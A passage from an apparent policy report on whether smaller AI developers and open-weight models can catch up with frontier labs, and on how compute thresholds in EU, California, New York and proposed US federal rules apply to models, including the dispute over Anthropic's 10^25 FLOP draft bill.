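| 8 | $3,700 | All three |

The non-profit reaches the capability in year 4. By then, the frontier developer's usual budget buys 91 times as much training as the capability requires, and the developer has probably found other capabilities.

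If budgets stay constant, the delay between two developers is also constant:

delay in years = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(annual fall in cost)

For the non-profit this gives 2.6 years and for the university group 7 years.

### When leaders keep their advantage

The delay grows if the leaders' budgets grow. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. In the example above, if the frontier developer doubled its budget every year while the others' budgets stayed the same, each year's frontier model would take the others five and a half months longer to match than the previous year's.

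Leaders also keep some of their methods private. OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips and probably get them more cheaply than outside customers do. In the model, leaders then have a better f_a and f_h than everyone else.

Performance ceilings reduce the leaders' advantage. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can hardly improve them. A ceiling can also be practical. If a voice-controlled device needs to recognise only a fixed list of commands, its owner gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, the performance effect no longer helps them, but the access effect still helps everyone else.

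Even then, leading developers may keep their customers. They can build their models into products people already use, or lower their prices because they operate at a larger scale. In direct contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, the side with a slightly better model may win most of the reward.

### The argument that small developers will catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that small developers will come close to the leaders even if the leaders' budgets keep growing, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

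They imagine two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for 10^20 FLOP. The small developer spends $1,000 on every later run, while the leader's budget grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold). The small developer's effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra operations, therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. After t years the difference in loss is

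loss gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)]

| Year | Leader's budget per run | Small developer's budget per run | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The loss gap is largest after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader outspends the small developer by more each year. Nobody could keep up such budget growth for long, but the gap changed little when Gundlach and colleagues modelled a leader whose spending growth slows or stops after five years.

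The timing is much less certain. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly as compute grows, the peak comes after about ten years.

The small developer falls further behind when the gap is measured in years. In year 10 it has as much effective compute as the leader had in year 5.2, so it is 4.8 years behind, and in year 15 it is 7.2 years behind. Its loss still gets closer to the leader's, so the *Meek Models* argument and the model by Pilz and colleagues are compatible. Whether the small developer is catching up depends on how much the remaining difference in loss matters.

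It may matter a lot. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error:

tokens needed ≈ 2.65 ÷ loss gap

By this calculation, an observer who could see the models' predictions would need 13 tokens to tell them apart at the peak and 30 in year 10, which is still only a sentence or two.

A small average difference can also hide a large difference on a few important tokens. Only a tiny share of ordinary text involves arithmetic, but predicting that share well requires learning the rules of arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and are also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, where a model is no longer trained only to predict a fixed body of human text.

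### Two measures of the same gap

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that whether the gap lasts depends on how performance is measured. The gap eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure without a limit, the gap lasts unless the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

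One example is how long a task a model can complete. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. The table compares a small developer's model with a leading developer's model that makes half as many errors, before and after both developers halve their error rates.

| | Error rate per step | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
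|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer, before | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Leader, before | 0.5% | 95% | 138 steps |
| Small developer, after | 0.5% | 95% | 138 steps |
| Leader, after | 0.25% | 98% | 277 steps |

The leader's advantage on the ten-step task falls from about five percentage points to two and a half, but its advantage in task length doubles, from 69 steps to 139. Users will soon see little difference between the two models on short, easily checked tasks, but a growing difference if they want to hand over a month of work. Under the scaling law in *Meek Models*, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much effective compute, so the small developer could still have a long wait.

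Fogelson and colleagues give chess as an example of a field where small developers have caught up for practical purposes. Chess programs can keep improving against each other, but a program running on a cheap smartphone can already beat any human player. Fogelson and colleagues expect AI to follow this pattern in some fields and to remain concentrated in others.

Both MIT papers assume that small developers share in the improvements to chips and methods. If the leaders keep most improvements to themselves, catching up takes longer, but Fogelson and colleagues argue that small developers still catch up on limited measures as long as the leaders share some progress.

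### What the leaders spend

Frontier budgets in 2026 are growing about as fast as *Meek Models* assumed. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing about threefold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

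These totals include the cost of experiments and of running models for customers, so they are not the cost of a training run. The chip time for GPT-5's final run would cost a little more than Anthropic spends in a day.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. This comparison is only a rough guide to how small developers are doing, because the companies behind the best open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), spend millions of dollars on a training run and are small only compared with OpenAI or Anthropic.

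From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as matching a closed model if it wins in just 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

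Other evaluators have used different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of models' hacking ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

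| Source | What the test covers | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January to May | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| CAISI | Several benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | April | About 8 months |
| Semafor, on the AISI study | Hacking | August | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October | 6 to 7 months |

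Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate of the lag is probably too low. Developers of open-weight models seem to train harder for public benchmarks, and closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate it somewhat if testers run open-weight models through outside services that degrade the results. Doubling Epoch AI's four months gives eight, the same as CAISI's estimate, so six to eight months is a reasonable central range for 2026.

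How a model compares with its rivals can depend on the test. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general ranking of text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly worse than the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

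The gap also seems wider on long tasks, as the argument about task length would predict. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes AISI's results on a simulated hacking operation in which a model must chain many steps together. AISI found a larger gap on this exercise than on narrow hacking tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model less than seven months older, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than one seven months older. This is only one exercise, but a leader's advantage should last longest on tasks of this kind.

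### Is the gap closing?

Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in its earlier analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. The lag has therefore stayed about the same or grown slightly, while the leaders' spending has multiplied. This fits the constant-budget version of Pilz and colleagues' model if the companies that make open-weight models have increased their spending at a similar rate. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an Epoch AI essay on whether developers with less compute can compete, includes a guess that the compute gap between American and Chinese companies has not changed much overall, although the gap in training compute has grown.

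However, the lag is shorter than the model predicts. If the cost of matching an earlier result falls 4.5-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should be 18 months behind. Even if it falls 15-fold, the higher of the two main estimates, the developer should be 10 months behind. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and used about an eleventh of the estimated compute. Developers who follow the leaders must have some advantage beyond shared progress in chips and methods.

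For people who only want to run a model, the gap is also fairly small. In August 2025, the best models that fit on a single gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may have been longer. But large companies such as Alibaba, OpenAI and LG pretrained many of these models, so the lag doesn't mean that someone with one gaming GPU could train a similar model.

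Individuals who start from scratch are much further behind. The $73 nanochat run only matched the seven-year-old GPT-2, and even $1,000 buys a far weaker model than DeepSeek or Moonshot can train.

### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap in compute?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's essay considers three ways companies like these could make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

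The leading developers probably have an advantage in inventing better methods because they can test more ideas. Some improvements also save more compute in larger training runs. Companies with little compute have a stronger reason to look for savings, though, and a failed training run costs them less, so they may take more risks. DeepSeek has produced several important methods. But most of the largest advances, including transformer language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

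Developers can sometimes copy a leader's advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model. The leaders can also copy other developers, especially those that publish their work.

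Training on the outputs of stronger models helps the followers most. DeepSeek used about 37 billion active parameters for its reasoning model R1 and then distilled it into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
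| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model kept most of R1's ability, but the smallest lost more than half of it on both tests. Distilled models may also do well on the tasks they were trained for and worse on others. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models are often weaker at recalling facts. A leading developer can also keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers, which leaves other developers less to learn from.

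The essay estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed for training several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin, since it mixes savings in data with savings in parameters and relies on a handful of models. Still, a several-fold saving would explain much of why Kimi K2.5 followed GPT-5 so quickly. It would also explain why companies that distill stay close behind the leading developers without overtaking them.

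### Why cheaper training can increase spending

When DeepSeek showed how cheaply it could train a strong model, many commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips. Epoch AI argued that spending would rise instead. The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price. In a simple model with constant elasticity,

change in spending = (fall in price)^(elasticity − 1)

where an elasticity of 1.5 means that a 1% fall in price increases the quantity people buy by about 1.5%. If the price falls 4.5-fold and the elasticity is 1.5, spending roughly doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, spending falls by about half.

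Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect a strong response. First, better methods make a large run more valuable, since the same $100 million now buys a better model. Second, cheaper AI can replace other things that companies pay for, above all human labour. The first reason applies to methods that still work at the largest scale, as most of DeepSeek's innovations should, but less to distillation, which mainly helps others catch up.

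The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. US spending on computing equipment rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of economic output in 2000, then declined as a share of the economy. Epoch AI suggests that buyers already had enough equipment, just as few people want a second mobile phone. Spending on AI could follow the same path if its main use is chatbots, but not if AI can take over a large share of human work.

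So far spending has risen steeply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected investment of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year, with usage growing faster than costs were falling. This shows that cheaper training doesn't always reduce spending, but not how much of the increase efficiency caused. Investors might have spent just as much for other reasons.

### Starting from someone else's model

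Most newcomers have little reason to pretrain a large model, because they can download one and pay only for post-training, which adapts it to particular tasks. Few academics in the 2024 survey pretrained any models.

Distillation costs far less than pretraining. Epoch AI reports that a developer can distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model using around 4 billion tokens of R1's output. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP by the rule of six, or 540 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At $3 an hour, this costs about $1,600, excluding the cost of generating the text. The main pretraining phase of Olmo 3, a model of the same size, took about 1,800 times as many GPU-hours.

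A developer can get a large improvement for that money. In Epoch AI's data on small models, Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on GPQA, while DeepSeek's distilled version scored 62%. A team from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations reached 60% with s1-32B, which also started from Qwen2.5-32B.

The basic model by Pilz and colleagues assumes that developers have access only to what they train themselves. This assumption fails when a company publishes a model's weights, because others can then obtain its capabilities for little more than the cost of running it. The company also cannot take the weights back. Pilz and colleagues contrast open release with online access, which lets a developer charge for use and block misuse.

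Newcomers that adapt open-weight models depend on other companies to keep releasing them, and those companies may stop. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open AI models in July 2024, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark only through its own services. It said it would eventually offer open versions of its new models. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases, while Baidu has moved towards open ones. A newcomer can keep using the open-weight model it has adapted, but without further releases it would fall behind unless it could afford to pretrain its own.

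### What still keeps newcomers out

A company needs much more than the price of one training run to compete at the frontier. Most of AI companies' research compute goes on experiments, and even MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. The leaders' clusters are so large that smaller companies would struggle to match their experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s. If all of it could work on one job at 40% utilisation, it would repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in less than an hour and a half. No real job would run that efficiently across so many chips, but OpenAI can clearly test ideas at a scale that would use up a smaller company's whole budget.

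Experienced researchers are expensive too. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Pay at the American companies is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and higher pay may be one reason.

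Data is a smaller obstacle for a first model than for a frontier one. Free datasets were enough for Nanochat's contributors, but data that only one company holds is harder to replace. Reasoning models also learn by trial and error, which requires large collections of tasks with checkable answers. Distillation can supply a starting point, but a company that wants to surpass the model it distilled probably has to build such collections itself.

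Chips may be the hardest of these to obtain. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while spending at Anthropic and OpenAI is growing three- to fourfold. Unless the extra spending is going on higher rents, these two companies are taking a growing share of the supply. Chinese companies also face American export controls. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies and has an interest in strict controls, says that they have world-class talent but that a shortage of compute holds them back.

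## Which laws use training compute, and which models do they reach?

The EU, California and New York have laws that impose duties based on an AI model's training compute. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the two states use 10^26. Two earlier US federal rules also used 10^26, but the Trump administration withdrew both in 2025.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Other conditions | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
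|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (a guideline) | Model can generate text, speech, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | Commission can add or exempt models | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
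| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
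| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Closed models only | Get a licence before exporting the model's parameters | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

Most of the models discussed so far fall below the higher thresholds:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nanochat record | 4.3 × 10^19 | No | No | No |
| Pythia-1B | 1.9 × 10^21 | No | No | No |
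| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model's legal status can differ from its place in this table. Some estimates leave out computation that the laws count, and a law applies only if the developer offers the model or does business in its jurisdiction.

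### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large runs in advance, the notification can be due before training ends.

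The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, taking into account its size, training data, test results and number of users. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without sending the whole Act back through the legislature.

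Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act gives no compute figure for deciding which models are "general-purpose". As a rough guide, its preamble treats a model as showing significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech would not qualify even with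 more compute, because its task is too narrow.

At $3 per GPU-hour, 10^23 FLOP costs about $210,000, so the lower threshold reaches many developers far from the frontier. Their duties are lighter, but they must still document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Olmo 3's developer, for example, would have little to do beyond the copyright policy and the summary.

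### California and New York

California's legislature passed its first compute-based bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the same thing happened in other states, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

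SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

The most extensive duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise the resulting assessments when they release a model. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill and praised its exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies.

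New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with different tests. The bill covered a model that used more than 10^26 operations if its compute cost more than $100 million, and a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53 and replaced the spending test for developers with the $500 million revenue test.

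The original RAISE Act and SB 1047 used tests based on the cost of compute, so they would have covered fewer models as compute got cheaper. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million on H100s at $3 per GPU-hour, so a $100 million test would exempt few models above the compute threshold today. If compute became four times cheaper, the same run would cost about $53 million and be exempt, and a run would need about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million. Under a revenue test, a developer's legal position depends on its income, regardless of what it pays for chips.

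Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the threshold. From 2027, the state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

### What counts towards the total

Researchers and regulators have no agreed standard for measuring training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. Legal totals include compute beyond that run.

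The EU counts all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. It makes exemptions, such as for exploratory research and teacher models. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data.

The same model can therefore have different compute totals under EU and California law. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data that it keeps private. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^26. If California's count excludes the synthetic data, the total there is 9 × 10^25, just below the state's threshold.

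The difference matters most when a developer starts from someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes legally responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Olmo 3 32B, that threshold is about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a model of the same size takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly 500 times less than the threshold. Almost everyone who adapts an open-weight model uses far less compute than the EU's threshold.

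If the original developer has not disclosed its compute, the modifier uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

California adds the compute used to modify a model to that of the original training run instead of comparing the two. Read literally, this means anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model that already exceeded 10^26 FLOP could count as a frontier developer, even if they add very little compute. The revenue test would still exempt most of them from the fullest duties. SB 1047 addressed this case explicitly, and would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a new model and one fine-tuned with less as a "derivative" of the old one.

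These details affect how easily developers can avoid a threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models after training, lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos had identified for getting strong capabilities while staying under a compute limit. Three of them inherit work from an earlier model:

- fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model
- reusing parts of existing models
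- expanding an existing model into a larger one

All three can be effective if the law counts only the new compute, but they are much less effective if it also counts the compute used to train the earlier model.

The fourth technique lets a finished model do more computation each time it answers. Ansari finds no duty tied to this computation in the EU's Act, the 2023 executive order or the UK's voluntary code. The EU does count the computation when a developer runs a model to produce training data, but not when customers use the model.

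### The two federal rules that the US withdrew

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the first government measure to use a compute threshold. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety test results. The order also covered clusters with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

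The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. The concern was that a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which mainly restricted exports of chips. It also required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework.

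Congress has not replaced either measure. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would require frontier developers to report to the government and undergo third-party audits, and would override some state AI laws, according to *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the two representatives introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

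### How many models will pass the thresholds?

A regulator needs to know whether it will have to oversee five models or five hundred. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold through 2028. They worked from the total supply of computation down to individual models:

1. They projected how much computation the world would use for AI each year. One source suggested growth of 6.3-fold a year and another 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which comes to about 4.1-fold.
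2. They assumed that 40% of this computation would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Experiments and running finished models would take the rest.
3. They assumed that the largest model each year would use between 5% and 50% of the training total.
4. They divided the remaining training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023.
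5. They drew models at random in each size range until they had used up its share of the compute, and then counted the models above each threshold.

The fourth step uses a historical pattern in which the models in each tenfold size range together received between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute as those in the range below. If the ratio is exactly ten, each range contains about the same number of models, because the larger models get ten times as much compute in total but each one needs ten times as much. When the largest models grow, a new size range opens above a fixed threshold and adds its own group of models every year.

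The forecast therefore rises quickly for fixed thresholds:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

To reach the medians, developers would have to release an average of about three new models a month above 10^25 FLOP from April 2025 onwards, and nearly two a month above 10^26. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models to increase each year, so most would come near the end of the period.

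A threshold could also move with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one so far. The median forecast for this rule stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

The weakest assumptions concern the largest model's share of compute and the growth of the total supply. If the largest run takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can work at that scale, compared with 20 if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the weights for the two growth rates are also a matter of judgement. Their data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many less prominent ones, and this omission is more likely to make the forecast too low than too high.

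The number of models that the EU regulates will differ from the number above 10^25 FLOP. Some Chinese models are never offered in Europe. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning were unsure whether the Act would cover image and video generators, and the Commission has since confirmed in its guidelines that it normally does. Kumar and Manning also warned that companies modifying existing models could add to the total, but the one-third rule should keep the number of such additions small.

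Judging by later models, training runs above the 10^26 FLOP threshold are still far from routine. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released four months after the forecast, was trained with two-thirds of that amount, while Grok 4 was trained with five times the threshold. The companies no longer publish their training compute, so the best new evidence came from a dispute over a draft law.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 10^25 threshold

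In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI, written mainly for the US government. It would apply to developers that build models needing more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation.

Covered developers would have to test their models for four kinds of danger:

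- biological weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

They would also have to publish the results, report on their overall risks every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the conditions for coverage at least once a year. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers might eventually add a threshold based on capabilities, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

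On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the bill translated the framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the threshold the next day in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation, Sacks argued that the leading models use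 about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would also reach developers of much weaker models. He also argued that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, which would protect the large companies from competition (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer a frontier amount of training compute. A run of that size costs about $21 million, which many companies can afford. But Anthropic's framework also includes a financial test. It would exempt a start-up that spent $21 million on a run unless the company also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or a research budget above $1 billion, enough for almost 50 such runs. Sacks's objection would hold for small firms and independent developers only if the bill dropped the financial test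 or set it much lower.

Sacks's point about what will "eventually" happen is stronger for larger companies. As training gets cheaper, more established technology companies with over $500 million in AI revenue will be able to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and many of them would be far from the frontier. The framework also has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, so it is unclear whether a high-revenue company that only fine-tuned someone else's large model would count as a developer.

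Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would mainly help large companies whose models are slightly behind the leading ones. It would not help small developers much, because the financial test already exempts them. A single 10^27 FLOP run would cost about $2.1 billion at the same prices, so nearly every developer at that level would already meet the $1 billion spending test.

Amodei had answered a similar complaint in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or spending threshold. SB 53 and the June framework both do this, though large companies can still benefit from rules that equally large rivals find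 harder to meet.

AI safety advocates criticised the draft for the opposite reason, mainly over provisions other than the compute threshold. The bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Hashim reports that it would let evaluators certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court.

The government would also have to meet a high standard of harm. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), it could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Cimino replied that this standard came from California law. California's SB 53 does use the same figures, but to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose. The standard for requiring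 a report can reasonably be lower than the standard for a ban, so the figures' use in SB 53 does not establish that they are suitable for deciding when to block a model. Cimino said that it was probably time to reconsider the figures and that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws.

The draft would apply to models trained with a tenth of the compute that SB 53 requires, but it would also take away the states' power to impose stricter rules.

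### Most Claude models are below 10^26

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said during the dispute that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. AI companies rarely disclose even this much about their training compute.

If McCandlish is right, most of these models are not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework if it has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, since its revenue is far above $500 million. But the law would not require a report for each new Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic already publishes such reports voluntarily. A competitor with similar models could choose not to, but a 10^25 FLOP threshold would require it to publish reports for any model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

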